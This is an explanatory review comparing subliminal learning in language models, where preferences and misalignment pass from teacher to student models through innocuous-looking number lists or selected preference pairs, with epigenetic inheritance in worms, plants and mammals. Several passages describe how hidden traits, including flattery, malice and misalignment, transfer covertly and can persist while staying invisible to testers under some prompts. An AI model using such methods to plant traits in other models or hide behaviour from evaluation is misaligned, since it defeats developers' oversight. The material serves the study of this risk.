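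Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, but they considered low-rank training part of the explanation of how the trait passes rather than a reason to dismiss it. Students under full fine-tuning did learn the teacher's push, but more weakly and less consistently.

A later paper, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), undercuts both positions. Feng and colleagues pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a much higher one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and the lowest ranks passed on the preference most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, the fully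 fine-tuned student and students of every rank they tried picked up the preference strongly.

Their explanation is that anything that pushes the student towards a simple solution, which engineers call regularisation, helps the trait to pass. A student with plenty of adjustable weights and little data can memorise the lists one by one. With more lists or fewer weights, learning one general preference becomes the easier way to fit them all. In line with this, a penalty on large weight changes also restored the effect in high-rank adapters. Training on the same 10,000 lists 40 times did not make up for having too few different ones.

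Low rank therefore matters, but a trait can pass without it. In the fully fine-tuned students that trained on large amounts of data, the weight changes did not appear to be low-rank. For each student, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait while keeping the student's writing coherent. Their main results therefore show what can pass under favourable settings, and a company that tunes its training for other purposes may see less of the trait pass to the student.

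Researchers have also disagreed about whether subliminal learning depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the change for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning failed with SGD because a small fraction of weights with very large gradients drowned out the weak, consistent signal. Nief and colleagues got it to work with SGD, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. Feng and colleagues got it to work with SGD on 100,000 different lists, but not on 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M using SGD and full fine-tuning together, so neither an adapter nor an adaptive optimiser is essential.

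### When the data contain the trait and the student misses it

A student may fail to acquire a trait because the data do not contain it or because training does not pick it up. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a way to distinguish these two causes. They searched for the system prompt under which a model assigns the highest probability to the teacher's numbers, without adjusting the model's weights. In theory, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the best prompt is the one the teacher had.

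In practice their search came close. On numbers from Qwen2.5-7B teachers, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the right animal. The search also succeeded on data from Llama models, whose students had barely learned any preference, so the trait was in the data even though ordinary fine-tuning had not passed it on. Two small changes to the training made the preference appear even in the Llama students. One added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, and the other trained only the table that turns tokens into activations.

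Tang and colleagues likewise separated the ability to pass on a preference from the ability to acquire one. They took copies of small models saved at different points in pre-training and paired them in every combination. A copy of Pythia-160M saved at step 85,000, for instance, was better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one. Its numbers influenced later copies more than they influenced that copy itself. A developer who finds that a model cannot pass a trait to itself has therefore not shown that the model's text is harmless to other models.

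### How much of the base model must match?

Cloud and colleagues worked with finished commercial models, which differ in many ways at once. Tang and colleagues used families of research models that let them change the starting weights and the training data separately. In each case they looked for students that chose the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did. Here are some of the results:

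| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has far more such students than chance alone would produce, so none of these shared properties is strictly necessary. But the gains are much smaller when the models differ. In Pythia, shared starting weights helped more than a shared data order, as one might expect from the theorem. In OLMo, shared starting weights gave no such advantage, and pairs with the same training text but different starting weights did slightly better than pairs with the same starting weights but different text. The strongest results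 between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's language, so a practical distillation run might show a weaker effect.

The negative result was clearer for a more useful trait, the ability to count letters in words. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model this skill and had it answer ordinary, unrelated instructions. When teacher and student were both Qwen3.6-35B, training on these answers improved the student's counting by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% after.

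Base models matter less in another form of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This method gives the student far more information about the teacher, including how likely it thought the word "bear" was at points where the text never mentions one. In a simplified version, hiding the probabilities of animal names sharply reduced transfer and almost eliminated it in one direction between two sizes of Pythia. Much of what passes between different models this way is therefore fairly explicit information about bears.

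### The student may learn a neighbouring trait

Most studies test only whether the student acquires the teacher's own trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) also measured changes in 29 related traits. A teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald. In 75.3% of 900 tests on cities, animals and colours, another trait gained more than the teacher's did, and it was usually a similar one.

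In one run, the teacher preferred vermilion. Early in training, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion all rose by similar amounts. By the end, red was more than 50,000 times as likely as in a control student, while vermilion was only about 1.2 times as likely. Such ratios look extreme because the probabilities they compare can start out tiny. Sperber might call red an attractor, since the student seems to reconstruct a rough idea of the teacher's colour and settle on a more familiar version. This is a guess, because Zhao and Zhong did not test whether students generally settle on common colours.

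These results make retention harder to estimate, because the estimate depends on how specific the tester's questions are. A tester who asks the student only about vermilion will find that almost nothing has passed, even though asking about red would show that a great deal has.

The teacher also strongly influences where a trait appears. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned on one kind of task, such as giving advice, in one field, such as medicine. Their students were most misaligned on the same kind of task, and the field mattered less. When the researchers kept the same teacher and changed the data, for example to mathematics problems, the amount of misalignment changed, but the teacher still determined which tasks and fields it affected most.

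### Ordinary language travels further

Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues got a hidden trait to pass between unrelated models by using ordinary text. Their method, logit-linear selection, doesn't need the teacher to write anything. It starts from an existing collection of questions, each with one answer that people or models preferred and one that they rejected. The teacher scores every pair:

$$w = \log \frac{R_s}{R_0}$$

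Here $R_s$ is the teacher's probability for the preferred answer divided by its probability for the rejected one, under a system prompt such as "You really love owls". $R_0$ is the same ratio without that prompt. Suppose the teacher is twice as likely to give the preferred answer as the rejected one without the prompt, and three times as likely with it. The score is then log (3/2), or about 0.41. The experimenters keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student to favour the preferred answers.

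Together, the pairs shift the student towards the prompt, even though each may look unrelated to owls. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with flattery and malice, using a small OLMo model to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to promote one trait or the other. Training on them strengthened the trait in that model and in four others, including a Llama and a Qwen model, compared with training on randomly chosen pairs. This looks like selection in the Price equation, with texts as the population, because every sentence existed before the teacher processed it.

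The effect probably passes between different models because any language model can pick up the tone and meaning of whole sentences. Hu and colleagues' search for prompts supports this, since it recovered descriptions of the trait from the chosen pairs even with a model unrelated to the teacher. Andrew Draganov and colleagues found a similar effect with a teacher's answers to everyday instructions. For example, a preference for the United Kingdom could pass to a different model even after strict filtering. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigation found that those answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot by reading the answers.

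### Epigenetic mark or custom?

The number lists do resemble an epigenetic mark in one respect, because the effect of each depends on what receives it. A mark has an effect only in a cell with the right molecules to respond to it, and methylation can produce the toadflax's odd flowers only in plants with a particular DNA variant. Day and Bonduriansky's "interpretive machinery" is a good name for what a student shares with a teacher built on the same base. The comparison suggests that changing the base model should weaken the inheritance of hidden traits, and it does. But Cloud and colleagues' theorem also implies this and explains why, so the biology adds little here.

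The analogy also has limits. Methylation sits on the DNA near the gene it silences, whereas the student model acquires its preference for owls from thousands of lists of numbers, none of which represents owls on its own. Transmission also depends on the training settings as well as the base model, and nobody chooses such settings for an embryo. Feng and colleagues got both 3% and 87% from the same numbers and the same base model by using different training settings.

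A trait that is visible in the text behaves more like culture. It can pass between unrelated models, much as a child can learn a song from a stranger. This comparison fits the preference-pair experiment less well, because the chosen pairs contain no obvious statement of the trait. The teacher in that experiment can pass on the trait by selecting text, without writing any of it.

If GPT-5.5 had a new base model, a goblin habit hidden in innocent-looking text from GPT-5.4 would probably have passed to it only weakly. But the examples OpenAI found in the fine-tuning data mentioned goblins by name, and a new base model would not have protected GPT-5.5 from those.

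## How many generations a transmitted trait lasts

Most experiments on hidden traits in language models stop at the first student model. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still listed as an open question whether such traits survive several rounds of distillation. Biologists have tracked non-genetic traits across generations for much longer, and much of what they know comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It produces a new generation every few days, and most individuals fertilise their own eggs, so the descendants of one worm have nearly the same DNA.

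### How worms pass on a silenced gene

To use a gene, a cell usually makes a working copy, called messenger RNA, and builds a protein from it. Researchers can switch off a chosen gene in worms by feeding them bacteria that make double-stranded RNA with the same sequence. Ow and Hall (2023) explain in *Inheritance of Stress Responses via Small Non-Coding RNAs in Invertebrates and Mammals* that an enzyme called Dicer cuts the double-stranded RNA into short pieces. Proteins of the Argonaute family pick up these small RNAs, which guide them to any messenger RNA with a matching sequence.

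Other enzymes, called RNA-dependent RNA polymerases, use that messenger RNA as a template to make many more small RNAs. Some of these enter the nucleus and cause the cell to put silencing marks on the proteins around the gene, so the cell makes less messenger RNA from it. In germ cells, these small RNAs work with HRDE-1, the main Argonaute that maintains silencing across generations. The polymerases make more of the small RNAs in the offspring.

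Without the fresh supply, the effect could hardly last. Houri-Ze’evi, Korem and colleagues (2016), in *A Tunable Mechanism Determines the Duration of the Transgenerational Small RNA Inheritance*, point out that each worm lays about 250 eggs. If a mother only shared out the small RNAs she had, each offspring would get 1/250 of them, which is a retention of 0.004. After four generations the dilution would be

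$$250^4 \approx 3.9 \text{ billion}$$

When a gene is active only in the body and not in the germ cells, its silencing is not re-amplified and disappears after a single generation, according to *Epigenetic inheritance of gene-silencing is maintained by a self-tuning mechanism* (Karin, Miska and Simons, 2023).

Jose (2024), in *Heritable epigenetic changes are constrained by the dynamics of regulatory architectures*, makes the same point about any molecules that cells pass on. Something must promote the production of each one, or growth and cell division will eventually dilute it away. The smallest arrangement that can last indefinitely is therefore a loop of two molecules that promote each other's production.

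### Why the silencing stops

It is unclear why a loop like this ever ends once it is running. Houri-Ze'evi and colleagues reported that the effect usually lasts one to four generations, and Karin and colleagues reported three to seven. Yet Vastenhouw and colleagues reported in *Gene expression* (2006) that one episode of silencing could be inherited indefinitely. Some of their worms lost the silencing in every generation, but the researchers bred only from worms that still had it. In the terms of the Price equation, this selection offset the losses in transmission, and the silencing lasted for more than 80 generations.

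Houri-Ze'evi and colleagues showed that when inherited silencing ends depends on more than the original small RNAs running out. They took worms with a gene that makes their germ cells glow green, silenced that gene in the parents, and then gave some of the offspring double-stranded RNA against an unrelated gene. They tried 11 of these "second triggers", none of which affected the green gene by itself, and all 11 prolonged its silencing. Repeating a second trigger in every generation prolonged it further, but second triggers had no effect if the first was given more than one generation after the original silencing.

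They propose that a feedback loop explains this. Worms make many native small RNAs, some of which suppress genes needed to make and inherit small RNAs. Foreign and native small RNAs compete for the same enzymes. A new trigger diverts enzymes from the native small RNAs, so these genes are suppressed less and older silencing is renewed.

In a mathematical model by Karin and colleagues, small RNAs promote their own production, silencing marks slow it down, and reproduction dilutes both. Gene silencing disappears in about a generation if a worm can produce small RNAs only slowly, and lasts indefinitely if it can produce them quickly. In a narrow range between these rates, small RNA levels persist for several generations and then collapse.

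It would be odd for worms to sit in such a narrow range by luck. Karin and colleagues argue that they are pushed there because all silenced genes share the same machinery. While few genes are silent, each gets plenty of enzyme and stays silent, so silent genes accumulate. Once there are too many, each gets too little and some become active again. The average duration then follows from a rule about queues known as Little's law:

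$$T = \frac{M}{\lambda}$$

$M$ is the average number of genes silent at one time, and $\lambda$ is the number that newly become silent in each generation. If the machinery can keep 50 genes silent and ten more become silent each generation, silencing lasts five generations on average.

The model fits some facts that are otherwise hard to explain. Mutant worms that lack a large class of native small RNAs can keep a gene silent for more than 300 generations, presumably because so much of the silencing machinery is available. Selection works because worms in the slow range differ in how strongly they silence a gene and pass those differences to their offspring. But Karin and colleagues designed the model to reproduce these facts, so testing its new predictions would provide better evidence. For example, it predicts that adding more of whichever enzyme is in short supply should increase both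 the number of silent genes and how long they stay silent.

An average duration can also mislead. In *Three Rules Explain Transgenerational Small RNA Inheritance in C. elegans*, Houri-Zeevi, Korem Kohanim and colleagues followed lineages of more than 20,000 worms. Descendants of the same mother were alike in how well they kept a gene silent, but descendants of different mothers differed dramatically, even though the mothers were genetically identical. Most lineages lost the silencing early and a few kept it far longer than average, so a single retention figure would describe neither group well.

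### Worms that avoid a bacterium their grandparents met

Worms may also inherit behavior their ancestors learned. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* strain PA14 attracts worms and then kills them, but worms that survive a day with it learn to avoid it. In 2019, Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton reported that these worms' descendants also avoid PA14 for four generations, without ever being exposed to it.

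In the standard test, researchers put a spot of PA14 on one side of a dish and a spot of OP50, the worms' usual laboratory food, on the other. They let the worms roam for an hour and then calculate a choice index:

$$\text{choice index} = \frac{\text{worms on OP50} - \text{worms on PA14}}{\text{worms on either spot}}$$

An index of −1 means that every worm chose PA14, and +1 means that every worm avoided it.

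Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025), in *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, tried at Harvard to repeat the finding. Trained worms reliably avoided PA14, but their grandoffspring (F2) did so in only one of nine results. Gainey and colleagues also measured the activity of *daf-7*, a gene that becomes more active in a pair of nerve cells when worms are exposed to PA14. It was more active in the offspring (F1) in all 21 experiments, but in the F2 generation in only four, all with worms raised at 25 °C instead of 20 °C. Varying the temperature, the lighting, the strain of worm and the source of the bacteria did not make the F2 effect reliable.

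Murphy's group replied in *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* (Kaletsky, Moore and colleagues, 2025). Their first explanation was that Gainey and colleagues had often left out sodium azide, a poison that paralyses worms at the first spot they reach, and chilled the dishes at the end instead. Without azide, worms can visit PA14, learn to avoid it and leave within the hour. Kaletsky and colleagues tested untrained worms with and without azide, and omitting it raised the choice index by about 0.5. This made the untrained worms appear to avoid PA14 already, which would hide any inherited avoidance.

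Azide cannot be the full explanation, because four of Gainey and colleagues' nine results came from tests that used it, and none of those four showed avoidance in F2. MacNeil (2025) makes a similar observation in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*.

The second explanation is that Gainey and colleagues' bacteria made too little P11, a small RNA found in PA14, for the F2 worms to inherit avoidance. Murphy's group had found that worms trained on harmless bacteria engineered to make P11 also pass on avoidance of PA14. PA14 makes different amounts of P11 depending on how it is grown. P11 levels were 6.8 times lower on plates at 15 °C, and 13.7 times lower in liquid, than on plates at 25 °C.

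Gainey and colleagues did not measure P11, but they incubated their training plates at 25 °C for two days, much as Murphy's group does. They also saw avoidance in F1 and argued that P11 must therefore have been present, because Murphy's group had earlier found no F1 avoidance when PA14 lacked P11. Kaletsky and colleagues answered that F1 worms can acquire avoidance by other routes. Nobody knows whether a low level of P11 could be enough to transmit avoidance for one generation but not for two.

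A third laboratory has since found the effect in the F2 generation, as Murphy's group did. *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports four trials that used azide in every test. Untrained worms scored about −0.4. F1 worms (19 dishes) and F2 worms (43 dishes) both scored significantly higher, though the effect was weaker than in the trained parents.

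| | Murphy's group | Gainey and colleagues | Akinosho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they stopped the worms | Azide, 1 M | Cold in five results, azide in four | Azide, 400 mM |
| Age at the start of training | Last larval stage | Mostly young adults | Last larval stage |
| Untrained worms | Preferred PA14 | Usually did not prefer PA14 | Preferred PA14 |
| Avoidance in F1 | Yes | Three of eight results | Yes |
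| Avoidance in F2 | Yes | One of nine results | Yes |
| Last generation tested | F4 or later | F2 | F2 |

In the F1 row, the test detected avoidance in the offspring only three times in eight. Such a test is unlikely to pick up a weaker effect in the grandoffspring, so Gainey and colleagues' results are better evidence that the effect is delicate than that it does not exist. On balance, avoidance in F2 looks real under the right conditions, but nobody can yet say exactly what those conditions are, so the effect is fragile in this report's terms, however many generations it persists.

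F2 may also be too early a generation to test for transgenerational inheritance. A worm exposed to PA14 already has embryos inside her, and the cells that will produce F2 form in those embryos before she lays them. Ow and Hall therefore count F3 as the first unexposed generation in worms, as in mammals. By that rule, neither Gainey and colleagues nor Akinosho and colleagues tested transgenerational inheritance, and the case for it depends on the Princeton group's F3 and F4 results.

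Worms trained with P11 alone show about the same avoidance as their descendants down to F4. In F5, the activity of the worm gene that P11 matches returns to normal, and the avoidance ends. The avoidance therefore seems to hold and then stop, whereas it would weaken steadily if each generation retained a constant fraction of it. Parents trained on living PA14 show stronger avoidance than their descendants, but Kaletsky and colleagues say this is because the parents also learned from illness and other cues, and that this learning is not passed on.

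### Plants keep some marks for much longer

Plants copy methylation more directly. When a plant cell duplicates its DNA, an enzyme adds a methyl group to the new strand wherever only the old strand carries one. Plants also erase much less methylation between generations than mammals do.

In 2015 Adriaan van der Graaf and colleagues estimated how often DNA methylation changes spontaneously in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant biologists use as a model organism. These changes, called epimutations, are far rarer than the end of silencing in worms. At sites of the most faithfully copied type, about six methylated sites in 10,000 lost their mark in each generation, and about three unmethylated sites in 10,000 gained one. At that rate of loss, about 94% of the marks would still be there after 100 generations.

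Frank Johannes and colleagues tested whether larger differences last too. In 2009 they described about 500 *Arabidopsis* lines with nearly the same DNA but different patterns of methylation. To make them, they crossed a normal plant with a mutant that had lost much of its methylation, kept only descendants with a working copy of the mutated gene, and let these self-fertilise for several generations. Many of the inherited methylation differences were still present after eight generations, and the lines differed heritably in height and flowering time. The mutation can also cause transposable elements to move, so some of the variation could be genetic.

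Other stretches of DNA in such plants regained their lost methylation within a few generations, because small RNAs guided enzymes back to them. Two marks of the same chemical type can therefore have very different lifetimes in one plant, depending on what else acts on them.

### Little agreement about mammals

The evidence that such effects last is much weaker in mammals. *Histone Methylation and Memory of Environmental Stress* describes the subject as extensively debated, largely because mammals erase most methylation in the embryo's germ cells. Mammals also have no known enzyme that re-amplifies small RNAs the way the worm's polymerases do, so it is unclear what would keep the signal from fading.

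Famine is the example people cite most often. People whose mothers were pregnant with them during the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45 had more metabolic disease as adults than their siblings who were not exposed in the womb, and their methylation differed near genes involved in metabolism. Ow and Hall also report higher rates of obesity and heart disease among the survivors' grandchildren, but say that nobody has determined whether inherited methylation is the cause. Even the survivors' own methylation differences may reflect which embryos lived rather than a response to hunger. Families also share diets, incomes and homes, and no one can run the experiment that would separate these influences from inheritance. The children of people who were in the womb during the famine are the F2 generation, which was exposed as germ cells, so an effect in them would not be transgenerational.

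### Ten generations of owls

Lineages of models are easier to control. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran restarted lineages of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for ten generations. They made the first teacher by fine-tuning the model on 90 short answers in praise of owls, the only text about owls used to train any model in the lineage. They had this teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on every continuation that passed a numbers-only filter. That student wrote the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on.

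The researchers asked each model 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, such as which species a podcast should feature. They asked each question three times and pooled the answers from three lineages, which gave 180 answers per generation. The teachers mentioned owls in 100% of their answers, the first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. At generation ten, the rates for the three lineages were 20%, 18% and 25%, so the result does not depend on a single lineage.

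Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because the teachers did well at producing usable number lists, so the lineages were not typical. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in the random seed, which determined the draw of examples and the adapter's starting values. All eight mentioned owls every time, but some also put words into their number lists, and the share of answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers also ran a lineage from the worst teacher, which supplied only 444 usable lists, and the preference did not get through. The decay rates therefore describe only lineages that got past the first step. Similarly, a result of 80 generations in worms describes only the worms the breeder chose to keep.

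The study also covers only one harmless preference in one small, fairly old model, trained with rank-16 adapters. With a larger adapter, the teacher wrote about owls in most of its number lists, so the filter removed nearly everything and the first student learned almost nothing. In a separate experiment, seven traits that were visible in the text also mostly decayed or stayed the same over repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

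### Present but silent

Vo and colleagues also measured how owl training had shifted the teachers' activations and used the average shift as a direction. They then measured how far each student's activations had moved from the base model's in that direction. To keep the test fair, they built the direction for each lineage from the teachers of the other two lineages.

This probe's reading fell less than the behaviour did. At layer 24 of the network's 28, the reading was about 0.75 of the teacher's value after one step and 0.58 after ten. At layer 8, it was 0.47 after ten steps.

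The gap was largest when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training. Generation-ten models then mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. The original teachers still did so about 80% of the time, so the questions did not cause the drop. Yet the probe's reading stayed above zero on every question in every lineage, at about 30% of its level with the default prompt. When the prompt told the models that they were ChatGPT, they mentioned owls in three of 180 answers.

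Without the default prompt, even first-generation students mentioned owls in only two of 180 answers, so the lack of owl answers without that prompt did not develop gradually over later generations. Students seem to learn the preference together with the prompt they train under, as did Nief and colleagues' students that preferred wolves.

A positive reading alone does not show that the owl preference is still there, because the lineage that never acquired the preference also gave positive readings under the default prompt, at 15–18% of its teacher's value. An intervention provides stronger evidence. Vo and colleagues took the shift that separates a generation-ten student from the base model and added it to the activations of an untouched base model. At the strongest dose they reported, the base model mentioned owls in 21% of answers with the default prompt and 19% without it. The same procedure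 with the lineage that had lost the trait produced no mentions of owls. So the tenth generation's weights still hold something that can produce the preference, though the researchers measured that shift under the default prompt, where the student does express it.

A developer who tested only without the default prompt would have concluded that the trait had disappeared in the first generation. The experiment does not show whether a model can pass on the trait when it isn't expressing it, because every generation wrote its numbers under the default prompt, which brought out the preference for owls.

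### Slow decay or a floor?

The first step has to be treated separately, because it is the only one in which the training data change from owl text to numbers. For the other nine, the average retention of the behaviour is

$$\left(\frac{0.211}{0.556}\right)^{1/9} \approx 0.90$$

If every step really kept 90%, owl mentions would halve about every six and a half generations and soon be too rare to notice.

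The probe does not behave like that. Its retention rose from about 0.955 a step in generations one to five to 0.985 in generations five to ten. Vo and colleagues found that a power law described it well:

$$\pi_k \propto k^{-0.11}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the reading at generation $k$. Each doubling of $k$ multiplies the reading by $2^{-0.11}$, or about 0.93, a drop of about 7%. The reading therefore falls by the same percentage between generations 1 and 2 as between generations 50 and 100. When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first seven generations, it predicted the readings for the next three to within 0.002.

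The decline in behaviour may also be slowing, with retention rising from 0.86 in the earlier steps to 0.93 in the later ones, but with 180 answers per generation the figures are noisy. The researchers fitted two curves to the behaviour data, one decaying steadily towards zero and the other towards a floor of 23%. For comparison, the table also extrapolates the probe's readings in two ways, using the power law and using the probe's average retention over the nine steps, about 0.97.

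| Generation | Owl mentions, steady decay | Owl mentions, with a floor | Probe, constant retention | Probe, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 25% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 9% | 23% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 3% | 23% | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 23% | 0.04 | 0.45 |

At generation ten, the two curves for owl mentions are three percentage points apart. A result based on 180 answers would vary by about that much by chance, so the observed 21% doesn't show which curve is right. The curve with a floor fits slightly better overall, but each generation trains on the last one's output, so the ten data points are not independent, and Vo and colleagues treat the floor only as a hypothesis. By generation 20, the curves would be 14 points apart, and the same test could probably distinguish them. The problem is worse for the probe, because a slow enough power law looks like a floor over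 any number of generations that anyone is likely to run.

According to the theory of iterated learning, when each learner in a lineage restarts from the same point and samples from its beliefs, traits drift towards whatever that starting point favours. The base model here hardly ever mentions owls, so the theory predicts that the mentions will eventually fall to almost nothing. A true floor at 23% would mean that these students do not learn in the way the proof assumes. Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether there is a floor, because it does not give the size of each step's effect on behaviour.

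### Copying does not dilute, but mixing might

The most basic problem for inheritance in worms is that a mother has a limited stock of small RNAs, so every extra egg leaves less for the others. Models have no direct counterpart to this problem. A file of 20,000 number lists can train one student or 250, and each gets the whole file, so the number of descendants doesn't affect how long a trait lasts. A model does have to generate new text for the next generation, as a worm has to make new small RNAs, but it can generate as much as the developer will pay for.

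Other data can dilute a trait. In Vo and colleagues' lineages, each student trained only on the output of one predecessor, whereas a company would usually mix in human text and the output of other models. Suppose the teacher's text is half of each training set, and that this halves the retention per step from 0.90 to 0.45. After five steps, less than 2% of the trait would be left, compared with 59% without mixing.

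A trait may hardly pass at all below some amount of training data. Vo and colleagues trained first-generation students on random portions of one teacher's filtered lists. A student trained on all of the roughly 19,700 lists mentioned owls in 53% of its answers. With 4,467 lists (23%), the rate was 15%, which is close to proportional. With 1,857 lists (9%), it was under 2%, well below proportional. In Karin and colleagues' model of the worm, too, only a trigger above a threshold starts silencing that lasts.

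These students just had less data, though, and nobody has yet run the same lineages with other text mixed in. Vo and colleagues write that when a model learns from several sources at once, the traits could dilute one another, interfere, or reinforce each other if the same trait arrives by more than one path. If reinforcement is common, a trait could last more generations than any figure in the table above, because a model would keep receiving it from related models in other lineages after its own lineage had lost it.

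## Whether a transmitted trait can be removed

By the tenth generation, Vo and colleagues' models no longer mentioned owls without the default prompt, but their weights still held something that could produce the preference for owls. So a trait that has stopped showing may still be there. A trait can seem to disappear in at least four ways, which differ in how easily it can come back.

Erasure destroys whatever carried the trait, so a later generation would have to acquire it again. Dilution leaves the carrier intact but mixes it with so much other material that the effect is too weak to notice, as might happen if a teacher model that prefers owls wrote only a hundredth of a training set. Silencing leaves the carrier in place but blocks its effect, as OpenAI's instruction about goblins did in GPT-5.5. In replacement, a new state takes over from the old one. A model trained to prefer cats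 will stop naming owls, but its answers don't show whether the old preference is gone or only weaker than the new one.

### Mammals clear their DNA twice

Mammals erase, dilute and replace epigenetic marks within a single life cycle. *Epigenetic reprogramming in mouse and human primordial germ cells* (Lee and Surani, 2024) gives figures for both rounds of erasure. The first happens after fertilisation and the second in the primordial germ cells, which later form the embryo's eggs or sperm.

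| Stage | Methylation in mice | Methylation in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm | 80% | 82% |
| Egg | 32% | 55% |
| Inner cells of the early embryo | About 20% | 30–35% |
| Embryo after implanting in the womb | About 75% | Over 70% |
| Primordial germ cells at their lowest | About 4% | 4.5% |

*A Unique Gene Regulatory Network Resets the Human Germline Epigenome for Development* (Tang, Dietmann and colleagues, 2015) reports the lowest human figure for DNA methylation, measured in germ cells from 14 embryos. Methylation in these cells had already fallen to 16% at five and a half weeks and reached 4.5% by week seven, while in neighbouring body cells it stayed above 79%.

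Cells lose methylation in two ways. Enzymes can chemically convert the methyl groups, or the cell can stop copying them onto new DNA strands when it divides. If it copies none, the methylation level halves at each division, falling from 75% to about 5% in four divisions. Both processes occur in the embryo after fertilisation. According to *DNA methylation mechanisms in the maturing and ageing oocyte*, enzymes remove methylation from the father's DNA before the embryo first copies it, whereas the mother's DNA loses methylation gradually over the next few divisions.

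Cells write new marks after removing the old ones. Imprints are marks that switch a gene on or off depending on which parent it came from. They survive the first round of removal, but the germ cells remove them in the second and then write new ones to match the embryo's own sex. A man's sperm therefore carry paternal imprints even on DNA he inherited from his mother. Sperm are heavily methylated in every generation, so a father's and son's sperm can have very similar marks even though the son's cells wrote all of theirs from scratch.

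Some regions escape full demethylation, and Lee and Surani report that in both humans and mice more than 90% of these regions are associated with transposable elements. In humans, about half the copies of one young family of these elements, SVA, stay more than 30% methylated throughout. The best-known examples in mice are the IAP elements, which *Transgenerational Inheritance of Environmentally Induced Epigenetic Alterations during Mammalian Development* describes as especially prone to causing mutations. An animal that fully demethylated them might end up with damaged genes. The element beside the agouti gene is an IAP, which helps explain why coat colour can pass through the egg when most marks cannot.

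Tang and colleagues also found resistant regions near genes linked to metabolic and neurological disorders, and suggested that these regions could carry epigenetic inheritance in people. But a mark that survives in the germ cells also has to persist through the next embryo and then have an effect. Lee and Surani say it is unclear whether any of the marks that survive in human germ cells do both.

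### Stress resets inherited silencing in worms

In worms, stress can end an inherited response early. Houri-Zeevi, Teichman and colleagues (2021), in *Stress resets ancestral heritable small RNA responses*, again used the parents' food to silence a gene that makes germ cells glow green. Soon after the offspring (F1) hatched, the researchers exposed them to one of three stresses: two hours at 37 °C, 48 hours in very salty conditions, or six days without food. All later generations lived in normal conditions.

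Each stress made the F1 worms glow more brightly than unstressed relatives, which means the silencing had weakened. The difference persisted in F2 to F5, although none of those worms had been exposed to the stress. By F6 the silencing had generally worn off in every group, so the groups could no longer be compared. The researchers had chosen doses that most worms survive, so that the average wouldn't change just because the worms with the strongest silencing had died.

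Stressing the worms in the F2 generation instead of F1 had no significant effect, much as a second trigger prolongs silencing only if it comes within a generation of the first. Worms moved from 20 °C to a mildly stressful 25 °C lost some of their silencing, but worms moved from 25 °C to 20 °C did not.

The worms seem to reset inherited silencing actively. Mutants with a defective p38 stress-signalling pathway did not reset it, and neither did mutants lacking MET-2, a protein that helps place silencing marks. But starving the worms before the silencing began also weakened it, even though there were no small RNAs yet for the stress to remove. Competition for shared enzymes may explain that result, so "resetting" could cover more than one process.

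Houri-Zeevi and colleagues then tested silencing that starts with small RNAs from the worm's own genome rather than from its food. Stress weakened this silencing too, but only in the stressed worms. Their offspring made the small RNAs again, and the silencing returned.

A trait can last a very long time and still be easy to remove by cutting off its source. *Environmentally-Induced Transgenerational Epigenetic Inheritance* (Casier, Boivin and colleagues, 2019) describes a stretch of fly DNA that began making a class of small RNAs after a mother supplied matching ones in her eggs. It kept making them for more than 200 generations, but a single generation without the maternal supply erased the state completely.

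### Restarting the model and filtering its data

A trait can return through a model's weights or its training data. Restarting from a saved base model removes the trait only from the weights, provided the base model lacks it. The owl preference was passed on ten times even though every generation restarted from the base model. Training one generation on unrelated data would probably have ended it, as happened with the flies.

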